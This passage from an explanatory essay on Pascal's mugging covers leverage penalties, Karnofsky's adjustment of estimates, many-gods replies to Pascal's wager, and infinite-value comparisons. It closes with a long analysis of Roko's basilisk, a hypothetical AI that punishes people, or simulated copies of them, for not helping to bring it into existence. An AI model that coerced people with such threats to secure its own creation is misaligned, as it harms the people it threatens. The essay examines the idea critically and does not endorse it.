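There is a worse problem when she considers many hypotheses at once. A 1/N chance of saving N lives adds 1 to the expected total, a 1/(N + 1) chance of saving N + 1 lives adds another 1, and so on forever. The sum is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the complexity prior. A hypothesis that takes L bits to describe then contributes about

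2⁻ᴸ × 1/N × N = 2⁻ᴸ

and by the Kraft inequality these contributions add up to at most 1. De Blanc's theorem doesn't rule this out, because no program can calculate the lower limits it requires once the probabilities include a factor of 1/N. N can grow faster than anything a program can calculate.

Yudkowsky considered this the best prior he knew of, but called the problem wide open. He could think of only one kind of reality in which the prior would give the true frequencies. In that reality, every possible program would exist as a universe, simpler programs would be more real, and each universe would divide its share of reality among its parts. He called the quantity being divided "magical reality fluid", a deliberately silly name to remind himself that he did not understand it.

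A related proposal, from the comments on his 2007 post, adjusts how much each person counts instead of adjusting the probabilities. A person counts for less when it takes more information to specify her universe and find her in it. Picking out one of N people usually takes about log₂ N bits, so each of them counts for about 1/N. Another commenter asked whether adding one very happy person to a universe of 100 even happier people would make that universe worse, by reducing how much the 100 count.

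### Penalising time and memory

A resource-based prior extends the complexity prior by also penalising a program's running time or memory. For example, it could give a program of L bits that runs for T steps a weight of 2⁻ᴸ/T. Simulating 3^^^^3 people takes at least 3^^^^3 steps, so the mugger's story would get a weight of at most 2⁻ᴸ/3^^^^3. Multiplying that weight by the number of victims gives at most 2⁻ᴸ.

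Yudkowsky called this a hack and doubted that explanations requiring more computation are less likely to be true. Such a prior favours his painted backdrop over billions of real galaxies, and it penalises quantum physics even more heavily. The general method for exactly simulating 300 interacting two-state particles on an ordinary computer has to track 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A rough simulation of one human mind and whatever it notices would take much less computation.

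If the backdrop produces exactly the same light as distant galaxies would, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so a better telescope could not settle the matter and the choice between them depends on the prior. A resource-based prior counts against distant galaxies even if nobody can affect them. The leverage penalty avoids this difficulty because it allows the universe to be enormous, provided that its inhabitants' fate does not depend on one person.

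### Karnofsky's adjustment

Charities also make large claims on weak evidence, usually in good faith. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, argues that one should adjust an estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and that a rougher estimate needs a larger adjustment.

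He takes an example from BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews gets (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13 = 3.97, and one with a hundred five-star reviews gets 4.88.

For charities, Karnofsky uses normal distributions. Suppose the prior for an action's value has mean 0 and variance s², and an estimate X has an error with mean 0 and variance e². (The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread.) Bayes' theorem gives an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

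adjusted value = (0/s² + X/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²) = X s² / (s² + e²)

A mugger's claim is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X. Karnofsky therefore sets the standard deviation of the error to X, which gives

adjusted value = X s² / (s² + X²)

The table uses s = 1, so one unit is one standard deviation in the value of ordinary actions. The last column is Karnofsky's case, and in the other two the error grows more slowly.

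| Estimate X | Error of 1 | Error of √X | Error of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

In Karnofsky's example, the adjusted value is highest at X = 1 and then falls towards zero as X grows, so a mugger weakens his case by promising more. This fits Karnofsky's intuition that a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than a threat to harm 100. Under a fixed discount, by contrast, someone who gives the claim a 99.99% chance of being worthless still values it at 0.0001X, which the mugger can make as large as he likes by raising X.

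The result depends on the error growing with the claim. If the error stays at 1, the adjusted value is X/2, which rises without limit as X grows. A growing error is a reasonable assumption for a stranger who can say any number he likes, but the formula also gives strange results for good evidence. If a careful study puts a project's value at 1,000 with an error of only 100, the adjusted value is 1,000/(1 + 10,000), or about 0.1.

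This happens because the normal distribution has very thin tails, so extreme values are very improbable. Under this prior, the chance that an action is worth at least 10 is about 10⁻²³, and the chance that it is worth at least 1,000 is below 10⁻²¹⁷⁰⁰⁰. For large claims, this penalty is much harsher than Hanson's, and it brings back the Muggle problem. Karnofsky notes that combining independent estimates that agree reduces the error. A hundred of them, each with an error of 10, would raise the adjusted estimate for a claim of 10 back to 5. But a claim of 1,000 would need a million independent estimates, each with an error of 1,000, to get back to 500.

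The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the post, agreed that estimates need adjusting but said that a normal or log-normal prior is wrong for Pascal's mugging. (A value is log-normal if its logarithm is normal.) He did not explain why, but the result does depend heavily on the prior. Suppose values start at 1 and the chance of a value above v is 1/v². With an error of X, the adjusted value of an enormous claim settles at about 2, which is the prior's average, so the mugger gains nothing by promising more. If the chance is instead 1/√v, the adjusted value grows to about 2√X, and a large enough promise makes paying the mugger seem worthwhile. This second prior is extreme, since its average is infinite before anyone makes a claim. A chance of 1/v lies between the two and declines at the same rate as Hanson's penalty.

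Karnofsky says his method extends to log-normal distributions if one applies it to logarithms. The result then depends on whether the error, measured in orders of magnitude, grows with the claim. If the error stays the same size and matches the spread of the prior, the method shrinks a claim of X only to about √X times a constant, and a mugger can still make that as large as he needs by claiming a larger X.

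Priors matter for ordinary charities too. Another commenter, David Barry, assumed that a charity estimated to save a life for $100 lay at the edge of the best 5% of charities working on the same disease. If the middle 95% of these charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ by a factor of only 10, a typical one saves a life for $260. Karnofsky accepts that people can reasonably disagree about the prior, because it isn't obvious whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general. He prefers to rely partly on intuition. Ord objected that the post doesn't separate the goal of maximising expected value from the question of how to calculate it. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post, replied that the goal may be right while explicit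 calculations are too difficult to be a good guide in practice.

### Errors in judging who is honest

Russell's dialogue about planning for the next mugger concerns a different error from Karnofsky's, which grows with the size of the promised reward. Russell's Pascal misjudges how likely the mugger is to be honest, and these mistakes do not depend on the size of the reward. His friend Arnauld observes that such mistakes can inflate expected values even when they look unbiased. Suppose the true probability is 10⁻¹⁵, and Pascal is equally likely to estimate it at 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻¹⁴. His average estimate is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, nearly four times too high, because a tenfold overestimate raises the average more than a tenfold underestimate lowers it.

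Pascal wonders why he should trust his impressions of muggers. If those impressions are uninformative, he should keep his original credence of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ whatever the man looks like. Arnauld replies that a person's appearance usually provides some information, so Pascal should adjust his credence a little, though he may misjudge by how much.

Pascal plans to apply the same discount whatever the reward, so he would still hand over his wallet if the mugger promised enough. To stop the mugger, the discount would have to grow at least as fast as the promised reward, and Pascal's mistakes about honesty don't justify a discount like that.

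Arnauld thinks the correction is more useful to donors, who might choose between nets that protect children from fever and a speculative machine that could help far more people. Nobody is raising the machine's promised benefits to match the donors' doubts, so a finite discount can change their decision. If projects that looked this good have achieved, on average, a fifth of what donors expected, a machine that seems three times as good as the nets is probably a worse choice.

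## When opposite hypotheses cancel out

A finite discount doesn't stop a mugger who can always promise more. Another reply is that paying him might cause the very deaths he says it will prevent. This is a counter-hypothesis, in which the recommended act causes the harm it was meant to avoid. If it is exactly as probable as the mugger's story, the two cancel, and only the cost of paying remains. People answer Roko's basilisk in the same way, by imagining an opposing AI. Philosophers had already worked out many of these arguments while debating Pascal's wager.

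### Rival gods

The table for Pascal's wager has one column for God's existence, in which only believers win the infinite reward. In the eighteenth century, Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could use the same argument just as well. Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* gives one column to a god who saves only Christians and another to a god who saves only Muslims. If both gods have a probability above zero, Christian belief and Muslim belief both have infinite expected utility. Non-belief still has only finite expected utility, so the unbeliever seems better off adopting some religion.

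Adding a god who saves everybody gives non-belief an infinite expected utility too, but a Christian would be saved by either that god or the Christian one. Critics of the wager therefore add a god who saves only sceptics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls him the Professor's God, who rewards people for humbly remaining sceptical when they lack evidence and punishes those who believe out of self-interest. The unbeliever only has to give this god a credence above zero, as Cromwell's rule requires, and can do so without believing in him and becoming a theist.

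The philosophers Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober suggested that undiscovered laws of nature, rather than a god, might give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain. Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, call this hypothesis "Atheism+". They also discuss a worry they credit to Homer Simpson, that people who have picked the wrong god make the right one angrier every time they go to church. A jealous god might prefer people who worship nobody to people who worship his rivals.

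### Leaving some gods out

Jeff Jordan, a defender of Pascal's wager, would consider only religions that are "genuine options", which excludes gods who seem bizarre or have no tradition behind them. Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, objects that this restriction is hard to distinguish from prejudice. He also describes a kind of atheistic Buddhism in which only people who clear their minds reach nirvana, and believing in God fills the mind with the wrong thoughts. This example counts against the claim that the wager at least supports belief in some god, even if it doesn't show which religion to follow.

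Jordan has also proposed using evidence to shortlist religions and then expected utility to choose among them. The philosopher Roy Sorensen replied that it seems irrational to drop a possibility one admits is real when the stakes are high enough. This objection is especially awkward for defenders of the wager, who tell unbelievers not to dismiss God for being improbable. If defenders may exclude the Professor's God as too unlikely, they must let unbelievers exclude the Christian God for the same reason.

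Others defend the wager only for Pascal's contemporaries, who they say knew of no possibilities except Catholicism and agnosticism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the educated French of the 1600s had learned about Islam from the Crusades, Greek and Roman paganism from the Renaissance, and Protestantism from several wars. *Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends* argues instead that some people are blameless, or even praiseworthy, for ignoring every religion but one. A Jewish Pascal, a Christian Pascal and a Muslim Pascal would then each bet on a different religion. But even if someone is blameless for overlooking a possibility, that doesn't make it less likely.

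In *A Better Version of Pascal's Wager*, Rota (2016) avoids this problem by requiring more evidence. He argues that a serious commitment to a Christian life is rational for someone whose credence in Christianity is at least one half. All the religions that exclude Christianity then have a combined credence of at most one half. This argument is much safer than Pascal's, but it no longer shows that a tiny probability is enough to make the commitment rational.

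### Why equal infinities seem to cancel

An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so a 90% chance of heaven has the same expected utility as a one-in-a-billion chance, and any god's reward can match any other's. *Pascal's Mugging* describes such infinities as "featureless and blank", which makes it easy to argue that they cancel.

Strictly speaking, the rewards tie rather than cancel to zero. If the table also contains an infinitely bad hell, the calculation includes ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. If ∞ − ∞ were zero, subtracting ∞ from both sides of ∞ + 1 = ∞ would give 1 = 0.

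The tie is hard to believe when the probabilities are very different. Duncan imagines an urn with a million marbles, one white and the rest black. One lottery ticket wins infinite happiness if someone draws a black marble, and another wins it if someone draws the white one. Both tickets have infinite expected utility, but the first is obviously better. George Schlesinger and Jordan proposed that when several options have infinite expected utility, one should choose the option most likely to produce the infinite reward. Under this rule, the Professor's God has to be at least as probable as the Christian god, not merely possible.

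Jackson and Rogers get a similar result by treating heaven as a finite amount of happiness each day, forever. They calculate expected utility over longer and longer periods and look for the ratio the totals approach. One heaven might provide 1 unit of happiness a day and another 100. Both totals grow without limit, but their ratio is always 1:100. If the first heaven has a 50% probability and the second 1%, they provide an expected 0.5 and 1 units of happiness a day, so the second is twice as good a bet.

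In their main example, Peter divides his credence among eight worldviews. He gives 50% to atheism, 20% to everyone going to heaven, 10% each to a Buddhist and a Platonic afterlife of limited length, 3% each to Islam, Hinduism and Mormonism, and 1% to Christianity. Atheism has the highest expected utility over 100 years, Buddhism over 100 trillion years, and Islam as the time horizon approaches infinity. Islam ranks above Hinduism and Mormonism, which Peter considers equally likely, only because the example makes its hell twice as painful as theirs.

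A religion can therefore become a better bet by threatening something worse, much as Bostrom's mugger does by raising his offer. Jackson and Rogers assume that nobody can experience infinite pleasure in a single moment. They note that if a person's pleasure in a finite time had no limit, some religion could promise enough to be the best bet even at an extremely low credence. Paul Bartha had also compared infinite rewards by their ratios, but he used infinities of different sizes instead of limits.

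With either kind of ratio, Atheism+ helps only atheists who give it enough credence. Jackson and Rogers expect most people to find some religion more likely. They answer the objection that anyone could invent infinitely many more gods by saying that every decision has infinitely many possible results, and that decision tables always leave most of them out. Leaving out the extra gods is reasonable, but only if they are improbable even when taken together or don't mostly favour the same choice.

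### How Ord compares infinite values

Toby Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* distinguishes infinities of different sizes by representing an endless life as the list of its running totals of utility. With one unit a day, the totals are 1, 2, 3, and so on, and Ord calls the number this list represents ω. With two units a day, they are 2, 4, 6, and so on, which is 2ω. If the first day of the one-unit life is worth nothing, the totals are 0, 1, 2, and so on, which is ω − 1. One list represents a larger number than another if its totals are larger from some point onwards. The same number system includes the infinitesimals that Lewis and Skyrms wanted for the dart, such as 1/ω.

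Suppose two gods with probabilities p₁ and p₂ offer heavens with the same k units of happiness a day, one to believers and the other to sceptics. Belief has an expected utility of p₁kω from heaven, and non-belief has p₂kω. The difference is

(p₁ − p₂)kω

which is zero if the probabilities are equal and infinite if they differ by any ordinary amount. Giving infinite values proper sizes therefore makes exact cancellation possible, but an ordinary difference in probability, however small, outweighs every finite consideration.

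Under Ord's method, if happiness grows from 1 unit on the first day to 2 on the second and 3 on the third, continuing forever, starting a day later reduces the total by ω, an infinite loss. Ord accepts this strange result because the delayed life is the same as the original with one unit of happiness removed from every day, which must make it worse. The method also can't always determine whether an afterlife would be worth having. One whose days are worth 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on has running totals of 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. Its value is either about ω/2 or about −ω/2, depending on an arbitrary choice in how one constructs the numbers.

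### Near-equality is not enough

The finite case needs only ordinary arithmetic. Suppose that complying with a demand costs c. A harm of size H follows refusal with probability p₁ and compliance with probability p₂. Then

expected value of refusing = −p₁H

expected value of complying = −p₂H − c

and complying is better by

(p₁ − p₂)H − c

If p₁ and p₂ are equal, this is −c, and one should refuse. Now suppose H is 10³⁰, p₁ is 10⁻²⁰, and p₂ is one part in a million smaller than p₁. The probabilities differ by 10⁻²⁶, and multiplying that by H gives 10⁴. The table uses a cost of 5, in the same units as H.

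| p₂ compared with p₁ | (p₁ − p₂)H | Advantage of complying |
|---|---|---|
| One part in a million smaller | 10,000 | 9,995 |
| Equal | 0 | −5 |
| One part in a million larger | −10,000 | −10,005 |

The cost determines the choice only if the two probabilities differ by less than c/H, which here is 5 × 10⁻³⁰, so they have to agree to within one part in two billion. If the harm were 10⁴⁰, they would have to agree to within one part in 2 × 10¹⁹. Nobody can estimate a magician's honesty that precisely, so it doesn't help to say that the opposite story is "about as likely". Balfour's mugger made this point against his victim's story about the soothing blue grocery shop.

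Duncan derives the same kind of condition for Pascal's wager, after replacing infinity with a finite number H, as large as the argument needs. Christian belief has the higher expected utility if its god is more probable than the sceptics' god by more than f/H, where f combines worldly gains and losses. Since H is enormous, f/H is practically zero. If the Christian god has a probability of 0.00002 and the sceptics' god 0.00001, belief has by far the higher expected utility, even though almost certainly neither god exists.

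Hájek objected that a finite heaven is unworthy of a perfect God, who could always have made a better one, and that rival sects could keep outbidding each other. Duncan replies that H only represents the idea that heaven is incomparably good and doesn't measure how good it is. This prevents the outbidding, but only by assuming that all the sects' heavens are equally valuable. That assumption doesn't hold for a mugger, who can promise any payoff he likes.

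### What could make two probabilities exactly equal

Under the principle of indifference, people should give equal probabilities to possibilities that their evidence gives them no reason to distinguish. The cancellation argument requires probabilities that are equal, not just similar, but whether the principle provides them depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example of a cube factory shows why. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and we know nothing else about them. If every length is equally likely, the probability that the next cube has a side of 1 cm or less is 1/2. But a cube with a side of 1 cm has a volume of 1 cm³, and the cubes have volumes of up to 8 cm³. If every volume is equally likely, the probability is 1/8. Treating the possibilities evenly therefore gives different answers for the same cubes, depending on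 whether we use length or volume.

The mugger's victim has the same difficulty. She might give a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to killings if she refuses and the same probability to killings if she pays. Or she might classify the possibilities by motive. A greedy magician kills if she refuses, a magician who despises gullible people kills if she pays, and so does one who wants to discourage people from giving in to threats. If each motive gets 10⁻²⁰, then p₂ is twice p₁, and with H at 10³⁰, paying is worse by 10¹⁰. If she thinks of a few more motives for punishing refusal, paying becomes better.

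Symmetric evidence is a better reason to give two hypotheses equal probability than a mere lack of evidence. Suppose someone faces two identical, unlabelled buttons, one of which will set off a bomb. Any reason she has to suspect the left button is an equally good reason to suspect the right one, so her credences should be exactly equal. She doesn't have to choose between different ways of dividing up the possibilities, because swapping the buttons leaves all her evidence the same.

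### The mugger's word

Commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* disagreed about whether the mugger's threat has this kind of symmetry. One asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely rather than less. The commenter wrote that typing QWERTYUIOP might cause enormous suffering outside our simulation, but we have no more reason to think it would cause suffering than prevent it, so people can type it without worrying.

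Another commenter answered that the mugger has said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict, whereas nobody has said anything about QWERTYUIOP. Suppose the threat and the counter-hypothesis start out equally probable, and the mugger's words are 1% more likely if the threat is real than if the counter-hypothesis is true. If p₂ is 10⁻²⁰, then p₁ is larger by 10⁻²², and with H at 10³⁰ the difference in expected value is 10⁸.

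The sceptics replied that because the mugger claims not to be an ordinary person, people's usual behaviour is no guide to his. If that claim is false, he has already told an outrageous lie for profit and nobody should trust him. He also has an obvious motive to exaggerate. Someone who could really kill a great many people might as well multiply the number by ten and ask for $10 instead of $5.

These are good reasons to think he is lying, but a lie alone doesn't make the hypotheses cancel out. A liar without magic powers kills nobody whether or not he gets the money, so he adds nothing to p₁ or p₂. The counter-hypothesis requires someone who has the powers and does the opposite of what he says. One commenter suggested that such a being might make threats only to test people, and so might behave quite unlike a human. Another saw no obvious reason why it would torture people only if it got the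 money. Even if its word is much less reliable than a person's, the correlation between what it says and what it does might still be slightly positive.

Another commenter warned that if someone pays whenever a threat is large enough, anyone can control them by making up a big number, and word will get around. Paying would then attract more muggers, some of whom might have a tiny chance of carrying out their own threats. This gives the victim another reason to refuse, since paying could lead to enormous harm. But it doesn't match the mugger's story step by step, so the victim has different arguments for paying and for refusing, with no obvious way to compare them.

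### Simple and complex cluelessness

Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) distinguishes between kinds of uncertainty about the unforeseeable effects of ordinary acts. Helping an old lady across the road might delay a driver, changing when he and his wife conceive a child and so which child they have. That child might become a tyrant or prevent a war. But walking past the old lady could have the same kinds of effects, and nothing suggests that either act is more likely to produce a tyrant. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. She argues that some version of the principle of indifference must apply in such cases, despite its difficulties, so the unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation and the choice can be based on the old lady's safety.

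In complex cluelessness, by contrast, a person has some reasons to think that one act will tend to have much better long-run effects, other reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Greaves gives the example of donating to a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives may affect the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments on both sides about the direction of this effect and about whether a larger population would be good. The opposing arguments don't mirror each other, so symmetry doesn't make them cancel out.

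Typing QWERTYUIOP is a case of simple cluelessness. The mugger's threat looks more like a complex case, because the victim has to weigh the mugger's statement against the possibility of a test and the danger of encouraging others. The choice between the Christian god and the sceptics' god, as Duncan describes it, also looks complex. He thinks both gods are very improbable, because a morally perfect god would not deny salvation to people for innocent beliefs. The philosopher Philip Quinn argued that nobody deserves infinite happiness, so God wrongs nobody by withholding it. Duncan replies that a teacher who hands out sweets no child has earned still treats the one child with red hair unfairly if she gives that child none.

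Duncan does not claim to have proved that such gods are impossible, so he gives them a probability of at most a small fraction of 1%. He considers the New Testament extremely weak evidence for the Christian god. On the other side, the wager assumes that the evidence for God is insufficient, and a god who provides too little evidence seems less unjust if he rewards people for withholding belief than if he rewards them for believing anyway. Duncan doubts that anyone can weigh scripture against this moral consideration finely enough to say that either god is, for example, 0.001% more likely. He concludes that the wager doesn't favour either choice.

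His conclusion doesn't follow if a rational person must have a precise credence in every hypothesis. She would then have a precise credence in each god, and unless these were almost exactly equal, she would have to act on the larger one, however little she trusted it. To avoid this, her credences must be ranges instead of single numbers. Some philosophers allow this, and Greaves considers it as a way of describing complex cluelessness.

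In the finite example, suppose the victim can say only that p₁ − p₂ lies somewhere between −10⁻²⁶ and 10⁻²⁶. The advantage of paying then lies between −10,005 and 9,995. On one common view, she may choose either option, because each is better for some values in her range. So expected value no longer requires her to pay, but it doesn't require her to refuse either, as it would if the two hypotheses really cancelled. She might still refuse by ignoring both hypotheses as too improbable to consider, but she would then be using a different decision rule.

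## Roko's basilisk and the opposing AI

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did too little to bring it about. Like Pascal's mugging, it combines a terrible threat with a small probability, but nobody delivers the threat, so people have to work out for themselves what such an AI would do. A common reply is that they can just as easily imagine an opposing AI that punishes people who helped the first one.

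### Roko's argument

A LessWrong contributor called Roko posted the argument on 23 July 2010. He was writing about Yudkowsky's proposal for a superintelligent AI that would pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. About 150,000 people die every day and such an AI could save many of them, so the sooner it exists, the better. Roko suggested that it might therefore punish people who had known about the risk of human extinction but had not given all their disposable income to reducing it. People who expected the punishment would give more. The AI could punish a simulated copy of anyone who had died in the meantime.

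The threat could only influence people who had thought of it, so the AI would have no reason to punish anyone else. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, some readers complained that Roko had put them in danger just by telling them about it. This explains the name, since a basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

To explain how a punishment could influence donations people made years earlier, Roko relied on ideas developed for Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor who is almost never wrong has prepared two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The player's choice can't change what is already in the boxes, but players who leave the $1,000 behind almost always get the million. Causal decision theory, the standard view, considers only what an act causes, so it recommends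 taking both boxes. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory recommends leaving the $1,000.

Roko's AI is in the position of the player in Newcomb's problem, and potential donors are the predictors. Punishing people uses up resources, which is like leaving the $1,000 behind. The money that people gave because they predicted the punishment is like the $1 million.

Roko did not want people to obey the AI. When a commenter said that threats of torture would bring a mob to the gates of Yudkowsky's institute instead of donations, Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted the designers to choose an AI that could not threaten people trying to reduce the risk of extinction. He also suggested that donors could escape cheaply by buying a lottery ticket and committing to give away the winnings, since some version of each donor would win under the many-worlds interpretation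 of quantum mechanics.

### The ban and the survey

Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, deleted the post within hours and banned discussion of it. The ban lasted until October 2015 and made the argument famous.

Many people took the ban as a sign that LessWrong's users accepted the argument, and a 2014 article in *Slate* described them as "freaked out". In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), the user RobbBB writes that other users promptly rejected the argument, both as a reason to build such an AI and as a reason not to. He also says that websites describe the basilisk as an argument for donating money without naming anyone who used it that way.

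A commenter on RobbBB's post thought this was too lenient toward the forum, because many users considered something like the argument plausible even if they rejected Roko's version. Yudkowsky said he had been afraid some unknown variant might work. Other users found the affair funny. In the 2014 discussion *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, one proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for Yudkowsky's institute.

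A 2016 survey asked current and former LessWrong users whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk. *Roko's basilisk* reports that 142 people (8.8%) said yes, 189 (11.8%) said yes but only because they "worry about everything", and 1,275 (79.4%) said no. About half of the 3,083 respondents reported in the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* answered this question. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not apply to users in general. People can also feel anxious about the basilisk without believing in it, and RationalWiki's editors heard from some who were distressed even though they were fairly sure the idea was silly.

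### A chain of conditions

Roko's argument requires at least four things to be true. The table gives each a made-up probability, assuming the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Probability | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds an AI of the kind Roko described | 1/10 | 10⁻¹ |
| It can model you accurately enough to copy you | 1/100 | 10⁻³ |
| The copy's suffering counts as yours | 1/10 | 10⁻⁴ |
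| The AI gains by carrying out the threat | 1/1,000 | 10⁻⁷ |

None of the four probabilities is extremely small, but multiplied together they come to one in ten million. In December 2010, when Roko wrote that he wished he had never come across these ideas, he put the probability of harm far higher, at around 1 in 500. Four equally likely conditions would each need a probability of about 21% to give that result.

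*Roko's basilisk* questions each of the conditions. Copying a dead person would require an enormous amount of information about her that no longer exists. The threat also depends on Yudkowsky's view that a sufficiently exact copy of a person is that person. Someone who rejects this view may still pity the copy, but she has no reason to fear for herself. Yudkowsky put the probability that a benevolent AI would torture people for not helping it at about zero, and said that if he expected a design to do this, he would build a different one. That is reassuring only if the designers can foresee what their AI will do.

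Multiplying probabilities in this way can also mislead. RationalWiki lists about a dozen conditions, and twelve conditions at 60% each multiply to about 1 in 460. A critic can make almost any claim look improbable by dividing it into enough steps, unless she raises the probability of each step to allow for the ones before it.

Some of the conditions may also be unnecessary. If the AI arrives while you are still alive, it can look up your donations and punish you directly, so it doesn't need to make a copy. Leaving out the two conditions about copying gives 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 10⁻⁴, a thousand times higher. A fair estimate has to add up the probabilities of the different ways the threat could come true.

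When someone in the original discussion thought a probability of 10⁻⁹ was too high, Roko asked why it should be so small and added that 10⁵⁰ lives were at stake. Multiplying the two numbers gives an expected 10⁴¹ lives. This argument has the same structure as Pascal's mugging, so anyone who accepts the multiplication needs another reason to dismiss the basilisk.

### Exact cancellation

The opposing AI might provide that reason. *Roko's basilisk* credits the reply to Yudkowsky, who reportedly said in the original discussion that one could postulate an opposing AI just as reasonably as Roko's. The paper's evidence is a screenshot of a comment. In his best-known comment from that discussion, Yudkowsky instead says to ignore such threats. According to RationalWiki, Roko came to a view similar to the opposing-AI reply, saying in 2020 that the many-gods objection works against the basilisk as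 it does against Pascal's wager.

One possible opposing AI is AM, the supercomputer in Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". AM hates humanity for having created it, kills almost everyone and tortures the five survivors. If a future AI would be like AM, people would do better to prevent it than to fund it.

The strongest version of the reply is that the two threats cancel exactly. Suppose giving up your disposable income costs 1 unit and either AI's punishment is a loss of 10⁹ units. If the basilisk has a probability of 10⁻⁷, giving avoids an expected loss of 10⁻⁷ × 10⁹ = 100 units. If an opposing AI is equally probable, giving also creates an expected loss of 100 units. Only the cost of giving remains, so you should keep your money. But if the opposing AI is half as probable as the basilisk, giving is better by 100 − 50 − 1 = 49 units. The cost determines the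 choice only if the two probabilities are within 1% of each other.

An obvious reason to expect a bigger difference is that people are more likely to build an AI they believe will punish anyone who fails to help than one they believe will torture its own supporters. An AI's interest in its own creation so seems to favour the basilisk over AM. People also build AIs for a purpose, so the AIs that come to exist will not be a random selection from all possible ones.

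This asymmetry is less clear than it looks, because an opposing AI could spare its own supporters and punish people for funding the basilisk instead. It would then have just as much interest in being created. A commenter on RobbBB's post imagined several such rivals competing for support. "Roko's Judge" would make the basilisk's threat and also reward its supporters. "Roko's Discounter" would offer the same terms for a cent, and "Roko's Benefactor" would offer the reward without threatening anyone. Someone replied that an AI could promise anything and then break its word.

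Threats might also make people less willing to build an AI, as the commenter who warned Roko about a mob expected. An AI with an interest in its own creation would then have a reason not to punish people who hadn't helped. It is therefore unclear which way this interest shifts the probabilities, but these arguments give no reason to think the probabilities are equal to within 1%. Unlike the two unlabelled buttons, the basilisk can't be swapped with AM or a rival bidder without changing the reasons for and against each.

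### No reason to favour either AI

RationalWiki's article makes a weaker claim, that people have no reason to think one AI "much likelier than another". But when the punishment is enormous, even a moderate difference in probability can still matter. In the example above, it was worth 49 times the cost of giving. The article also says that neither AI is likely enough to consider. This is a separate proposal to ignore small probabilities, and it would work equally well if nobody had thought of an opposing AI.

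The article also says that people who read about the basilisk know as little about the motives of future AIs as they did before. This is nearly right. Unlike the mugger, who at least tells his victim what he will do, no future AI has told anyone its plans. Roko was about equally likely to write his post whether or not such an AI will ever exist, so the post is not evidence for it. The post may still draw a reader's attention to reasons she had overlooked, which she then has to evaluate.

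Her position is closer to Greaves's complex cluelessness than to the simple kind, because the arguments on the two sides differ. Suppose she can say only that the opposing AI is between half and twice as probable as the basilisk. The advantage of giving then lies between −101 and 49 units. On the common view that either choice is permissible in such cases, she can keep her money or give it away without making a mistake. Because giving is also permissible, this version of the reply is less reassuring than exact cancellation.

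### Counting more probable hypotheses first

*Roko's basilisk* also gives an argument that doesn't require the two AIs to be equally probable. An expected-value calculation has to include every hypothesis, and the paper says that the many hypotheses that are more probable will affect the result much more than a single detailed and improbable one.

Considering only the basilisk is certainly a mistake. But a hypothesis's effect on the choice depends on its stakes as well as its probability, so a more probable hypothesis doesn't necessarily have a greater effect. The table shows roughly how much each hypothesis adds to the expected advantage of giving, in the same units as before. The opposing AI is again half as probable as the basilisk.

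| Hypothesis | Basilisk at 10⁻⁷ | Basilisk at 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| No AI cares who gave (almost certain) | −1 | −1 |
| Basilisk | +100 | +0.1 |
| Opposing AI | −50 | −0.05 |
| Total | +49 | −0.95 |

The most probable hypothesis determines the result in the last column but not in the middle one, so this version of the reply works only if the basilisk's probability is low enough relative to its stakes.

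The article argues that the probability is low enough because the basilisk is only one of a huge number of possible AIs. This does make any exact design improbable, but a donor's decision depends on the total probability of all the AIs that would punish her for keeping her money, compared with the total for those that would punish her for giving it. Most possible AIs would do neither, so their number doesn't affect the comparison.

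The argument works much better for someone who cares about everyone equally and accepts Roko's figure of 10⁵⁰ lives. If her money changes the probability of human extinction by even 10⁻³⁰, the expected difference is 10²⁰ lives. Even if the basilisk punished all of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, each with something a million times as bad as death, the harm would equal only 10¹⁷ deaths. She should therefore decide by whether the money makes extinction more or less likely, and can practically ignore the punishment. However, this calculation also multiplies a tiny probability by enormous stakes, so it won't persuade anyone who distrusts that method.

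### Punishing people after the fact

Another reply doesn't depend on how probable the basilisk is compared with its rivals. Once the AI exists, nothing it does can increase the donations people made in the past, so punishing them would waste resources. This assumes that the AI chooses its acts by their effects, as causal decision theory recommends. Roko imagined an AI that would follow a decision theory more like Yudkowsky's and might carry out the threat anyway.

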